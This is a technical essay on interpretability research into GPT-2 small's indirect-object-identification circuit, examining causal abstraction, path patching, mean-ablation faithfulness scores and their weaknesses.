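Interchange intervention accuracy cannot distinguish the position model from the mixed model, as the models' predictions suggested. Both score six out of six on these averages when judged only by the winning name.

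The models differ in how closely they can fit the six average logit differences. The name model has one free value for each token condition, the position model has one for each position, and the mixed model has a constant and two weights. When these are chosen to minimize the mean squared error, the error is 5.4 for the name model, 0.66 for the position model and 0.01 for the mixed model.

A graded measure is also better suited to cases where the clues conflict. After the swap from "John, Mary, John", the average is −0.99, close enough to zero that "Mary" may well still have the higher logit on some prompts. Under a yes-or-no score, each of these would be a complete failure of the mixed model, even if the predicted value was off by only a little more than one logit. Makelov and colleagues give a similar reason for using logit differences to study single components, since a component that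 helps consistently but rarely decides the answer has little effect on accuracy.

The published averages do not show how often the winner changes. An average of −0.99 could come from prompts that all lie near −1, or from a mixture of strong preferences in both directions. The appendix therefore does not establish an interchange intervention accuracy for any of the three models. It does establish that the mixed model predicts the average effect of each swap, which is a weaker form of approximate abstraction than agreement on individual prompts.

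The mixed model also predicts less in advance than the position model, because its weights are fitted. The position model predicts which name will win after every swap, while the mixed model predicts only that each signal has a constant effect, and the sizes of those effects come from the data. Wang and colleagues fitted two numbers to six results, so the formula could have failed, and its success is some evidence for it. But nothing in the algorithm explains why position should count 2.3 times as much as the name.

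### Where the two signals come from

Earlier heads must bring the position of S1 to S2, where the S-Inhibition heads read it. The obvious candidates are the Duplicate Token heads, which attend to S1, and the Induction heads, which attend to the token after S1.

Wang and colleagues tested this by patching the outputs of both classes together. When the source prompts had an altered position signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-Inhibition heads. When the source prompts had a different repeated name in the same position, the drop was less than 8% of the S-Inhibition effect. These two classes therefore supply most of the position signal and very little of the token signal.

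The token signal probably needs no such help, because the residual stream at S2 starts with the embedding of "John" and a head that attends there can copy the name directly. The position of the earlier "John" does need it, because a word's embedding doesn't record where else the word occurs. On this reading, the two signals meet only at S2, and the S-Inhibition heads carry both to END.

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, reached a similar conclusion without any swaps. They took one activation and searched for other prompts that produce nearly the same one. The activation encodes whatever those prompts have in common and has lost the information that varies freely among them. For example, if every matching prompt has "John" as the repeated name but the places and objects differ, the activation encodes the name. To find such prompts, they trained a small transformer to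 generate them from the activation, then ran each one through GPT-2 small to check that it matched.

The S-Inhibition heads contained both the name of S and the position of S1. Induction head 5.5 contained the position but not the name, which agrees with the upstream swaps. Huang and colleagues disagreed with the original description on only three of the 26 heads (0.1, 0.10 and 5.9), all of which are Duplicate Token or Induction heads. The upstream result therefore fits these two classes as a group better than it fits each member. Wang and colleagues patched the group together and did not measure each head's contribution.

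Being able to read information out of an activation doesn't show that the network uses it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), for example, describes the Duplicate Token heads as moving both the name and the position of S to S2. This may be true, but the upstream swaps show that the answer hardly depends on this copy of the name. S2 already holds the name, so a second copy would add little.

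Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, swapped the state at S2 between paired prompts in six models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. In all six, the task depended on small subspaces of several dimensions at two sites, and no single direction at S2 reliably controlled the answer.

### What "position" means

The position signal encodes where S1 is, which could mean its absolute position (such as the fourth token of the prompt), its distance back from S2, or its slot (first or second of the two names).

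Wang and colleagues tested absolute position with source prompts that had a longer opening, which shifts both occurrences of "John" to later positions without changing the distance between them. The logit difference was 3.56 before the swap and 3.57 after it. Swapping the same four heads reverses the answer when S1 changes places with IO, so the lack of change here can't be explained by the heads having no effect. The signal does not depend on absolute position, at least for shifts of this kind.

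The longer opening changes neither the distance nor the slot, so the test cannot distinguish between them. The six swaps cannot distinguish between them either, because the slot and the distance change together. In the usual example, exchanging the first two names increases the distance from six tokens to eight. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to be mostly distance, but they called the question open and one of the most interesting to pursue.

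Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoders to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, in the hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing. Several of the directions that matter for IOI depended on whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". Three kinds of prompt change that preserved this relation kept 93% of the logit difference. Replacing "and" with "alongside" made performance worse, even though S1 stayed in the same position.

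This result makes sense given how the Induction heads work, though it would be strange if the network measured distance. The heads attend from the second "John" (S2) to the token just after the first (S1). In the original templates, that token is "and" if S1 is the first name and a verb such as "went" if S1 is the second. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* treats the identity of this token and the position of S1 as equivalent descriptions of the position signal. An Induction head normally copies the token it attends to. If it does the same here, it brings "and" or "went" to S2, and either word is enough to identify S1's slot. That would explain how heads known for predicting the next token could supply a position, which Wang and colleagues had left open.

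The Duplicate Token heads attend to S1 itself, so they would have to get the same information from another source. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy position embeddings, but did not check the weights.

On prompts from the original templates, the choice of label for the high-level variable makes little practical difference to the causal abstraction claim. Every template joins the two names with "and", so "first slot", "before *and*" and "followed by *and*" are always true or false together, and a two-valued variable is correct under any of these labels. The choice matters only on prompts where the descriptions are not equivalent, and there "slot" would lead to wrong predictions.

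### From an appendix to a benchmark

Mueller and colleagues made this analysis a task in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Its high-level model is the mixed model with the weights given earlier, 0.048 + 2.005 p + 0.768 n. Position has 2.6 times the weight of the name, compared with 2.3 times in the 2022 formula. Mueller and colleagues fitted these weights without random names, so the random-name rows in the original appendix offer a rough check. With n set to zero, the formula gives 2.05 and −1.96, while Wang and colleagues measured 2.45 and −1.96. The prompts differed, so even a perfect formula might not match these measurements exactly.

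Without random names, p and n have only four combinations, and the formula has three fitted numbers, so the four averages can deviate from the formula only if the effect of the name depends on the position. This makes the formula a useful target for comparing methods but a weak test of the algorithm behind it.

Wang and colleagues always replaced the full output of the four heads and relied on the source prompt to change only one signal, so their swaps could not isolate the part of the output that carries that signal. In the benchmark, an interpretability method must find the part of the same heads' output that carries one variable, and the experimenter then swaps only that part. If the network stores position and name separately, it should be possible to change one without the other, even when the source prompt differs in both.

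Consider the source with "Mary, John, Mary", where both signals are inverted. The formula's prediction depends on what the experimenter swaps:

| What is swapped | Predicted logit difference |
|---|---|
| nothing | 2.82 |
| position only | −1.19 |
| name only | 1.29 |
| both | −2.73 |

The score is the mean squared error between the formula's prediction and the network's logit difference after the swap, so lower is better. The table shows the errors that trivial methods would get on such a source if the network followed the formula exactly. A method meant to isolate position that instead swaps everything would be off by 1.54, for a squared error of 2.4. A method meant to isolate the name that changes nothing would have the same error, so an error of that size on the name variable is no evidence that a method has found anything. Changing nothing for position, or everything for the name, would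 give a squared error of 16.1.

Even a perfect method would not score zero on real prompts, because the formula gives one number for each combination of p and n, while the network's logit difference also varies with the names, the template and the object. The score therefore reflects both the method's error in separating the variables and the network behaviour that the formula leaves out.

The benchmark compares several ways of separating a variable from the rest of an activation:

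- **Full vector** swaps the entire activation and serves as a baseline.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** learns a set of directions by gradient descent, using the outputs that the high-level model predicts after each swap.
- **Desiderata-based masking (DBM)** learns which coordinates to swap. These can be the network's own coordinates, principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of method that Kissane and colleagues used.

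DAS performed best across the benchmark as a whole, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the network's own coordinates. In one task scored by interchange intervention accuracy, the variable was the continent of a city. On this task in Llama-3.1 8B, DAS averaged 75% across layers, compared with 68% for masking the raw coordinates, 64% for masking autoencoder features, and 53% for swapping the full vector.

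This ranking compares how well the methods find variables, but a good score on IOI would still depend on two choices Wang and colleagues made in 2022. They chose the location, so the task does not test whether other heads carry the same signals. They also chose the variables. A method can succeed at separating position from name even if the position variable is really about the word "and", because the benchmark's standard IOI sentences do not distinguish these two possibilities.

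The 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task was built on this benchmark. It provided 10,000 training prompts and a hidden test set with names and objects that were not in the public data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports no new scores for the position and name variables because the only team in the causal-variable track submitted nothing for IOI.

That team entered two extensions of DAS, each with a non-linear step added during training. On the city task in Llama-3.1 8B, the extensions raised the average for the continent variable from 75% to 84% and 83%. The team entered only one extension for the "carry the one" variable in the same model, and it scored 53%, against 54% for ordinary DAS. The organisers warn that a flexible non-linear method may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network, and they ask for further controls before the gains are treated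 as discoveries about the model.

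## Path patching and the claimed connections between heads

Swapping the S-Inhibition heads' output tests one place in the network. The published account of the circuit also describes connections between heads, such as the S-Inhibition heads' effect on the Name Movers' queries. Most of the evidence for these connections comes from path patching, a method that Wang and colleagues introduced for this purpose.

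### Four forward passes

A path patching experiment needs a base prompt, a source prompt, a sending head and one or more receivers. A receiver is the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the network computes the logits. In the original experiments the base is an IOI prompt and the source is an ABC prompt from the same template with three new names, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". The method has four steps:

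1. Run the source prompt and record every activation.
2. Run the base prompt and record every activation.
3. Run the base prompt again, with the sender's output set to its source value and every other head frozen at its output from step 2. Save what each receiver would compute.
4. Run the base prompt a last time, setting only the receivers to their saved values and letting everything after them run normally.

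The result is the change in logit difference between the last run and an ordinary run, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Freezing stops other heads from passing the change along. Suppose the sender is Previous Token head 4.11 and the receivers are the S-Inhibition heads' values at S2. Head 4.11 writes at S1+1, and only another attention head can carry its information from there to S2, so with the other heads frozen, the effect is exactly zero. Without freezing, the Induction heads would carry the change to S2, and the experiment would show an effect between heads that have no direct connection. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an unfrozen variant to rank pairs of heads and acknowledges that the resulting score does not establish direct communication between them.

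Step 3 recomputes the MLP layers rather than freezing them, so a "direct" connection is any route that avoids other attention heads. Seven MLP layers lie between Duplicate Token head 0.1 and the values of S-Inhibition head 7.3, and they can transform the information on the way. Path patching therefore does not show that head 7.3 reads the information in the form head 0.1 wrote it.

### From connections to variables

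Causal abstraction is about variables, and a connection is not a variable. The recursive interchange intervention of Geiger and colleagues gets around this. With base b, source s, sender H, frozen heads F and receiver R, its two levels are:

r* = the value of R in N_H←s, F←b(b)

patched output = N_R←r*(b)

Because r* comes from a mixture of two prompts, it may be a query or a value that no single prompt produces. An alignment built only from real prompts would then not map it to any value in the high-level model.

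The alternative is to give each connection its own node. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, do this by copying every part of the network whose output goes to more than one place. Their example is a network with two layers, each of which adds its result to what came before:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. Labelling the appearances separately gives a function of four inputs:

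G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four inputs are equal, the new function gives the same output as the old one. To patch only the connection from f₀ to f₁, the experimenter sets x₃ to the source input and leaves the other three at the base input.

For instance, let f₀ double its input and f₁ triple it, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. The ordinary output is 12. Patching only the connection from f₀ to f₁ gives 3 × (10 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 36, while patching f₀ everywhere gives 3 × (10 + 1) + 10 + 1 = 44. The second patch changes the output by 32, of which 24 passes through f₁ and 8 goes straight to the output. The two parts add up exactly because each is a separate term in the output sum.

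In the expanded network, path patching is an ordinary interchange intervention on a node, and the inserted value is the one the sender produces on the source prompt. An alignment could assign that node to a high-level variable, such as "the slot that the Induction heads pass to the S-Inhibition heads". The form of the experiment is therefore compatible with a causal abstraction claim.

### Tracing the circuit back from the logits

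Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, using the heads they had just found as the next receivers.

| Receiver | Senders found | Circuit's logit difference without the senders' class |
|---|---|---|
| Logits at END | Name Movers 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 2.11 |
| Logits at END | Negative Name Movers 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 |
| Name Movers' queries at END | S-Inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.24 |
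| S-Inhibition heads' values at S2 | Duplicate Token heads 0.1, 3.0 | 0.60 |
| S-Inhibition heads' values at S2 | Induction heads 5.5, 6.9 | 0.97 |
| Induction heads' keys at S1+1 | Previous Token heads 2.2, 4.11 | 1.31 |

The last column gives a sense of scale, but its figures come from a different experiment, in which the circuit is run by itself with a whole class of heads ablated, including its weaker members. The intact circuit scores 3.10. The original paper plots the effects of single connections. The figure for the Name Movers understates their role because the Backup Name Movers take over much of it.

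For the Name Movers, Wang and colleagues tested only connections into the queries. They left out the values because the copying test suggested what those contain, and the keys because IO comes early in the sentence, so its keys probably hold little that is specific to the task. The assumption about the keys now looks doubtful, because the "second item" feature that head 9.9 matches in Franco and colleagues' BABA traces would enter through them.

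A head can also have opposite effects through different inputs to the heads it feeds, which a single arrow between two classes doesn't show. Duplicate Token heads 0.1 and 3.0 raise the logit difference through the S-Inhibition heads' values and lower it through their keys. The three "fuzzy" heads raise it through the keys, and Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads amplify the position signal.

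Each experiment tests one step and lets the network run freely after the receiver. The result for the Previous Token heads therefore shows only that they affect the Induction heads' keys and that this matters to the answer by some route. Four separate results make it plausible that the effect continues through the S-Inhibition heads' values and the Name Movers' queries, but the original work did not test the whole path in a single intervention.

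Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They ablated the S-Inhibition heads and the nine earlier heads of the circuit in pairs, one from each group. If one head works through another, ablating the second should reduce the first's effect. In all 36 pairs, each head's effect was smaller once the other was ablated, by between 0.004 and 0.503 in logit difference. This is expected if the heads are connected in series, though the smallest of these reductions are negligible.

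A real connection can explain only part of what the receiving head does. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues examined the same kind of link as the table's last entry, from a previous token head to the keys of induction heads, in a two-layer transformer running on web text. They kept only the paths in the textbook account of induction and replaced the input to all other paths through the induction heads. The textbook account explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the loss. Allowing more paths, including ones that match several earlier tokens rather than one, raised this to 73.5%. Wang and colleagues ran no comparable test of how much of the Induction heads' behaviour on IOI prompts comes from the Previous Token heads.

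The backward search is now largely automatic. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the ACDC method starts at the output, patches one connection at a time, and deletes the connection if patching it changes the output measure by less than a chosen threshold. Researchers still have to interpret the remaining connections.

### A source prompt without a repeated name

In the position model, the intermediate variable is the slot where the repeated name first appeared. In "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Alice gave a drink to" no name is repeated, so the variable has no value. The abstraction condition covers only interventions that the alignment can translate, and the alignment cannot translate patching in activations from this prompt. The path patching results therefore do not yet show whether the position model is an abstraction of the network.

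One response is for the high-level model to specify only that the answer depends on the connection, not what the connection carries. A large effect is good evidence for this weaker claim, and other researchers also associate path patching with this kind of claim. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares circuits across languages, notes that path patching by itself only identifies important heads. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, divides the field's claims into comparisons of a network with a simpler model and claims about a component's effect, and puts path patching in the second group.

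The other response is to add a value, "no repeat", to the high-level variable. The last rule would then have no name to exclude, so it should not favor Mary or John. This prediction applies only to an intervention on the whole variable. Patching one of four S-Inhibition heads removes an unknown share of the signal, and the high-level model predicts only that the logit difference should shrink.

In the closest available test, ablating all four S-Inhibition heads leaves the circuit with a logit difference of 0.24. This fits the prediction of a tie, since it is close to the zero that the 2022 formula gives when both signals are absent. The test is not quite the required intervention, because it replaces the heads' outputs with averages over ABC prompts instead of values from a single ABC prompt.

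Even an exact tie would not identify what the heads carry, because every candidate predicts a tie. The table shows this for the connection from the Induction heads to the S-Inhibition heads' values. The names in the base prompt are Mary, John, John. Each entry gives the predicted change in logit difference after path patching from that source.

| What the connection carries | Tom, Anna, Alice | Anna, Tom, Tom | John, Mary, John |
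|---|---|---|---|
| The slot of S1 | falls | no change | falls |
| The name of S | falls | falls | no change |
| Only that some name is repeated | falls | no change | no change |

ABC prompts fill in the first column, where all the rows agree. Filling in the other columns requires the same four steps with different source prompts. Wang and colleagues used such prompts when they swapped the position and token signals, and their results for the Duplicate Token and Induction heads together match the first row. But that experiment replaced the heads' outputs for every later component, so it supports a claim about what the heads write, not specifically about what passes along this connection.

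Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give an example of how the source determines what an experiment can detect. GPT-2 small continues "The organization estimates that 50-" with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowers this to 82.5%, but giving the head a different number lowers it only to 88.0%. The head probably helps the network recognise that the token is a number, and any source containing a number preserves that information.

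When Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched single heads on IOI prompts using activations from ABC prompts, Induction head 5.5 had the second-largest effect of all 144 heads. When they used source prompts with the two names exchanged, all four Induction heads fell out of the top 26. They attribute the change to the smaller distance between the prompts, which reduces the interactions between heads. If the exchange applies to every occurrence of the names, there is also a simpler explanation. The repeated name stays in the same slot, so patching a head that carries only the slot would change nothing. The ABC result shows that head 5.5 matters, and the contrast between the two sources hints at why.

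Averaging across prompts hides as much here as it did for the swaps of the S-Inhibition heads. A mean logit difference of zero could come from a difference near zero on every prompt or from large positive and negative differences that cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend measuring the change on each prompt before averaging, so that opposite changes cannot cancel.

### Comparison with causal mediation

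Path patching applies causal mediation analysis to a path through the network instead of to one of its parts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their version is equivalent to what the causality literature calls a path-specific effect. They state explicitly that this is localisation, which finds where a behaviour happens without considering what the parts compute.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also test a stronger prediction than Wang and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues changed a connection that might matter and looked for a drop in performance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues change every path that is unimportant under a hypothesis and predict that the output will stay the same, so an incomplete hypothesis can fail. An interchange test with a high-level model involves a still stronger prediction, because researchers change something important and predict the new answer.

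Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out a second complication, which is that the effect of a head depends on which prompt supplies the rest of the network. They measured it in both directions:

effect of removal = Y(IOI) − Y(IOI, with the head's output from ABC)

effect of insertion = Y(ABC, with the head's output from IOI) − Y(ABC)

For Name Mover 9.9, insertion raises the logit difference by 2.575, while removal lowers it by only 0.294. The gap between the two effects measures the head's interaction with the rest of the model. Later heads are not frozen in these experiments, so they can adjust when 9.9 is removed. Path patching to the logits freezes them, which helps explain why Wang and colleagues found a large effect for the same head.

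The nine earlier heads (Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token) show the opposite pattern. All rank in the top 26 by removal effect, but their insertion effects are close to zero (0.020 for head 5.5). Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that these heads contribute only when the downstream heads are active.

Part of this follows from the choice of logits. An ABC prompt made with new names contains neither Mary nor John, so the Name Movers can't copy either name. A signal about which slot to avoid can therefore have little effect on the difference between the Mary and John logits, however well the network uses it.

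A better test would compare the names that the ABC prompt does contain. Suppose the experimenter inserts the S-Inhibition heads' output from "Mary, John, John" into a run on "Tom, Anna, Alice". The position variable now has a value, the second slot, so the position model predicts that the network will favour Tom over Anna. The name model predicts no preference, because neither name is John. Although ABC prompts cause trouble as sources, they would make good bases because they have no position signal of their own.

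### Attention and copying

Three findings about the Name Movers involve no intervention. Their attention to IO averages 0.59, and they score above 95% on the copying test. The more a Name Mover attends to a name, the more strongly it writes in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples.

Attention alone does not show what a head takes from a token. The correlation helps with this, but it is less surprising than it seems. A head's output is a weighted sum of values, so the amount it writes in the direction of a name N is:

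Σⱼ aⱼ (u_N · W_O vⱼ)

Here u_N is the vector that the network uses to compute the logit of N. If the value at the name's position contributes a steady amount per unit of attention, a strong correlation follows from the architecture. The finding is therefore mainly evidence that these values reliably point in the direction of u_N. It describes what the head writes but doesn't show whether later layers use it. The evidence for that is the path patching result from the Name Movers to the logits.

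Wang and colleagues' copying test is a calculation on the weights that starts from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer. In the real network, a Name Mover reads the stream eight or nine layers later, and the calculation omits what many other components write to it in between. The test shows that the weights can copy a name, and it is reasonable to expect that they do so on IOI prompts, but it does not check this with the input the head actually receives.

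Each finding has a natural counterpart as an interchange intervention:

- **Attention.** Give the Name Movers the attention weights from a source prompt where IO stands in the other slot, and leave their values alone. If attention selects the answer, the network should now output "John".
- **Copying.** Leave the attention weights alone, and replace the values at the IO position with those from a prompt that has "Anna" there. If the heads copy what they attend to, the logit of "Anna" should rise and that of "Mary" should fall. This would also test the causal reading of the correlation.
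- **The answer as a whole.** Replace the Name Movers' complete output with their output on another IOI prompt. The network should give the answer to that prompt.

Wang and colleagues ran none of these. In their closest result on attention, swapping the S-Inhibition heads' output shifts the Name Movers' attention to S1 and changes the answer, but the swap also reaches every other component after the S-Inhibition heads. *Talking Heads* (2024) studies the link between the S-Inhibition heads and Name Mover 9.9 more closely, comparing a score computed from the weights with one measured on IOI prompts. This helps to show how the heads communicate but adds no evidence about the copying step.

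There are two partial tests for the answer as a whole. Asiaee ran the network on a corrupted version of an IOI prompt, restored the outputs of three Name Movers from the original prompt, and recovered 96.4% of the original logit difference. Restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2%. This is consistent with the claim that the Name Movers' output contains the answer, but the score compares only the two names and does not test whether the network would output a new one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) exchanges the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 between the prompts in each of 300 pairs, at strengths from 0.25 to 4 times a full swap. The full swap is an interchange intervention, but the study uses it to learn how other heads respond and leaves out Name Mover 10.0.

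A failed swap of the Name Movers would be hard to interpret because several Backup Name Movers also attend to "Mary" on an IOI base prompt and write her name. They would keep doing so while the three Name Movers wrote "Anna", so an alignment for the answer variable would probably have to include some of these heads too.

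## Ablating everything outside the circuit

Path patching changes one connection and leaves the rest of the network alone. To test whether the 26 heads are enough for the task, Wang and colleagues instead left the circuit running and ablated all the other attention heads at once. They then measured how strongly the network still preferred "Mary" to "John". The ablated network kept 87% of the full model's average logit difference.

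### The faithfulness score

Let F(C) be the average logit difference over IOI prompts when only the circuit C runs, and F(M) the same average for the full model. The faithfulness score is the gap between the two:

|F(M) − F(C)| = |3.56 − 3.10| = 0.46

A gap of zero would be a perfect match. The 87% is the same result expressed as a ratio, 3.10 / 3.56. A logit difference of 3.10 makes "Mary" about 22 times as probable as "John", compared with 35 times in the full model.

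The researchers ablated the 118 heads outside the circuit at every token position, and the 26 heads inside it at every position except where each head has its role in the circuit. Name Mover 9.9, for example, ran normally only at END.

As in their other ablations, they replaced each output with its average over ABC prompts from the same template, computed separately for each head and position. They decided against setting the outputs to zero because zero is an arbitrary value, later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and zeroing gave noisy results in practice.

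A mean ablation removes whatever varies across the averaged prompts and keeps whatever they share, so the choice of prompts matters. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would still give later heads the information that a name was repeated. If the prompts also had the same name order, the average would contain the slot of S1 too, the stronger of the two signals that the S-Inhibition heads pass on. In an early version of the work, the researchers mistakenly used averages that preserved information helpful for the task, so some parts of the circuit looked unimportant when they were not. Averaging over ABC prompts, in which no name is repeated, fixes this.

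### Why this is not an interchange intervention

An average activation may never occur on a real prompt, so it need not correspond to any value in the algorithm. In the small two-input network, the average of h₁ over the four inputs is 0.30, which none of them produces. Similarly, a head in GPT-2 small that copies names writes "Tom" on one prompt and "Anna" on another, so its average output is a faint mixture of many names. Mueller and colleagues note that several researchers prefer patching from real prompts for this reason.

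Even if every average were a reachable state, the experiment would not set any variable for a name or a slot. The name, position and mixed models are therefore all compatible with a score of 87%, or even 100%.

The ablation still supports the weaker claim that the network would keep most of its average preference for IO if the attention heads outside the circuit always produced their template averages. The information in those heads that varies from prompt to prompt is therefore mostly unnecessary for the average score. The ablation doesn't measure what the heads contribute equally on every prompt, since the averages preserve it, or what the MLP layers contribute, since they kept running.

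The result is still informative, because the test ablates all the outside heads together and many small losses could have added up to a large one. The score would also have fallen sharply if a head outside the circuit had been the only source of the repeated name's position.

### Averages that agree and prompts that do not

The faithfulness score compares two averages, and these can agree while the circuit and the model disagree on every prompt. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3 on one prompt and 4 on another, and the circuit's is 7 and 0. Both averages are 3.5, so the gap is zero, but the circuit is off by 4 each time. In general,

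|E[f_M] − E[f_C]| ≤ E|f_M − f_C|

where f_M and f_C are the logit differences on a single prompt and E is the average over prompts. The reported gap of 0.46 is therefore only a lower bound on the circuit's average error per prompt.

An anonymous reviewer for ICLR, a machine learning conference, raised this problem. The researchers replied that averaging is linear, so the average difference equals the difference of the averages. This is true of signed differences, but not of ratios or of absolute differences taken on each prompt, where positive and negative errors cannot cancel.

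Lawrence Chan, who helped write the replies to the reviewers, later agreed with the reviewer on the facts. Chan thinks the circuit is probably overfitted to the metric, and says that it does not hold up well under the average absolute difference. But Chan still considers the average logit difference the right measure, because the aim was to explain why the model does well. Using a measure that counts every deviation would require explaining noise too. For example, it would take a great deal of explanation to reproduce a randomly initialised network's outputs exactly, even though the network does nothing interesting. Chan adds that this defence depends on the purpose, and that someone who wants to understand a model's failures needs more than an explanation of its average success.

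The defence is weaker for a claim of causal abstraction. Approximate abstraction also allows averaging, but only after the experimenter has compared the network with the high-level model on each intervention. The faithfulness score instead compares averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Chan separately worries that an explanation can score a high percentage of this kind and still miss most of what made the model worth explaining. Suppose that random guessing gives a loss of 10, the trained language model reaches 2.1, and an explanation reaches 2.6. The explanation has recovered 93.7% of the improvement, but 2.6 might be the loss of a model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size.

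### 3.10 or 2.62?

The original paper contains a second value for the circuit's score. To check minimality, the criterion that the circuit has no idle parts, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of heads K for each head v such that removing v makes a clear difference once K is gone:

minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

An appendix lists both terms for all 26 heads. For Name Mover 9.9 the set K is empty, so the second term should be the intact circuit's score, 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. The appendix gives 2.62, which is 74%.

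This does not look like a misprint in one cell. Removing head 9.9 takes the score from 2.62 to 2.26, and the next row starts at 2.26 and removes head 10.0. The rows for the Negative Name Movers also fit 2.62 better than 3.10. The circuit scores 3.13 without head 11.10, 3.27 without head 10.7, and 4.07 without either. If the full circuit scores 3.10, removing each head separately adds only 0.03 and 0.17, but removing both adds 0.97. If it scores 2.62, the increases are 0.51, 0.65 and 1.45, which is much closer to what we should see from two heads that each have a strong effect.

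The scores for the circuit with a whole class of heads removed, such as 0.24 without the S-Inhibition heads, come from the same appendix, so they should probably be compared with 2.62 as well.

The source of the mismatch is unclear. The conference abstract by Wang and colleagues counts 28 heads instead of 26, so the circuit changed at some point and some numbers may come from an earlier version, although the appendix lists exactly the final 26. Alternatively, the two experiments may have used different samples of ABC prompts for the averages, which can change the score considerably.

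Oddly, the score also ranks half the circuit above the full one. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues built a naïve circuit from 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the Negative and Backup Name Movers and the three "fuzzy" heads. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. The case for including the other 13 heads must therefore rest on other evidence, mainly what happens when the same heads are removed from both the circuit and the model.

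### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test while varying details that might seem unimportant. They also compared the methods of seven earlier papers on circuits and localisation, and no two were the same. For the IOI circuit, they found the following:

| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
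|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | heads | connections between heads | much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Replacement value | mean over ABC prompts | value from one ABC prompt | lower |
| Token positions | distinguished | ignored | lower |
| Prompts in each mean | around seven per template | more | higher |
| Calculating the percentage | average, then divide | divide on each prompt, then average | much higher |

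BABA prompts also score consistently higher than ABBA prompts, although the original percentage combines the two.

The first row matters most for the published account, which specifies connections as well as heads. Ablating only heads leaves every connection among the circuit's 26 heads intact, including some that the account excludes, such as a direct connection from the Previous Token heads to the Name Movers. The original test therefore evaluated a larger circuit than the one the paper describes. When Miller and colleagues kept only the described connections, the average score was close to 150%, meaning that the isolated circuit preferred "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does. This score is about 50 percentage points from the whole model's 100%, while the original 87% was only 13 points away. Miller and colleagues find the result concerning because this version of the test best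 represents the hypothesis in the original paper.

The second and fourth rows probably show the same effect. Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value on a randomly drawn prompt, which is the same as using a mean over a single prompt. If that prompt is "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", the outside heads contribute information about Tom, Anna and Alice. Averaging over many prompts largely cancels out the names, and averaging over a few cancels them only partly. This fits Miller and colleagues' suggestion that noisy means push the network towards particular wrong answers, while precise means only remove information.

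To reproduce the 87%, they had to take the mean over only about four prompts, and the score kept rising with larger samples. They guess that the original code divided the requested number of prompts among the templates, leaving few for each. If so, the published figure depends partly on an unintentionally small sample, and a larger one would have given the circuit a higher score.

Resample ablation is closer to causal abstraction than mean ablation. If all the replacement values come from the same source prompt, the test is an interchange intervention on the heads outside the circuit, and under the hypothesis the answer should not change. The lower score for resampling suggests that part of the 87% score under mean ablation depends on replacement values that are milder than those from any real prompt.

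#### The spread between prompts

The scores also vary widely between prompts, even with the same method. Miller and colleagues calculated the percentage separately for each prompt and found that the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50 percentage points. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

Those extreme values come mostly from dividing by very small numbers. If the full model barely distinguishes the names on a prompt, with a logit difference of 0.02, and the circuit's difference is 2, the score is 10,000%. This also helps explain why dividing before averaging gives much higher percentages. But the interquartile range is not sensitive to such outliers, so it is good evidence that the circuit often departs from the model on ordinary prompts too.

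Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit should have scores that vary little across prompts as well as a good average. Otherwise, the search may have selected heads that happen to balance very high scores on some prompts against very low scores on others. They recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

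#### The ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues argue that these differences often can't be settled by finding the correct method, because there isn't one. They show why with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Because the program is known, everything the network does is known too.

One of these networks calculates, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. An attention head in the second layer uses its connection from the input only to get the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input of a given length. Resample ablation does not affect this connection, because the replacement contains the same positions. Zero ablation removes the positions, and the network fails. It is therefore correct to include the connection in the circuit under zero ablation and to exclude it under resample ablation.

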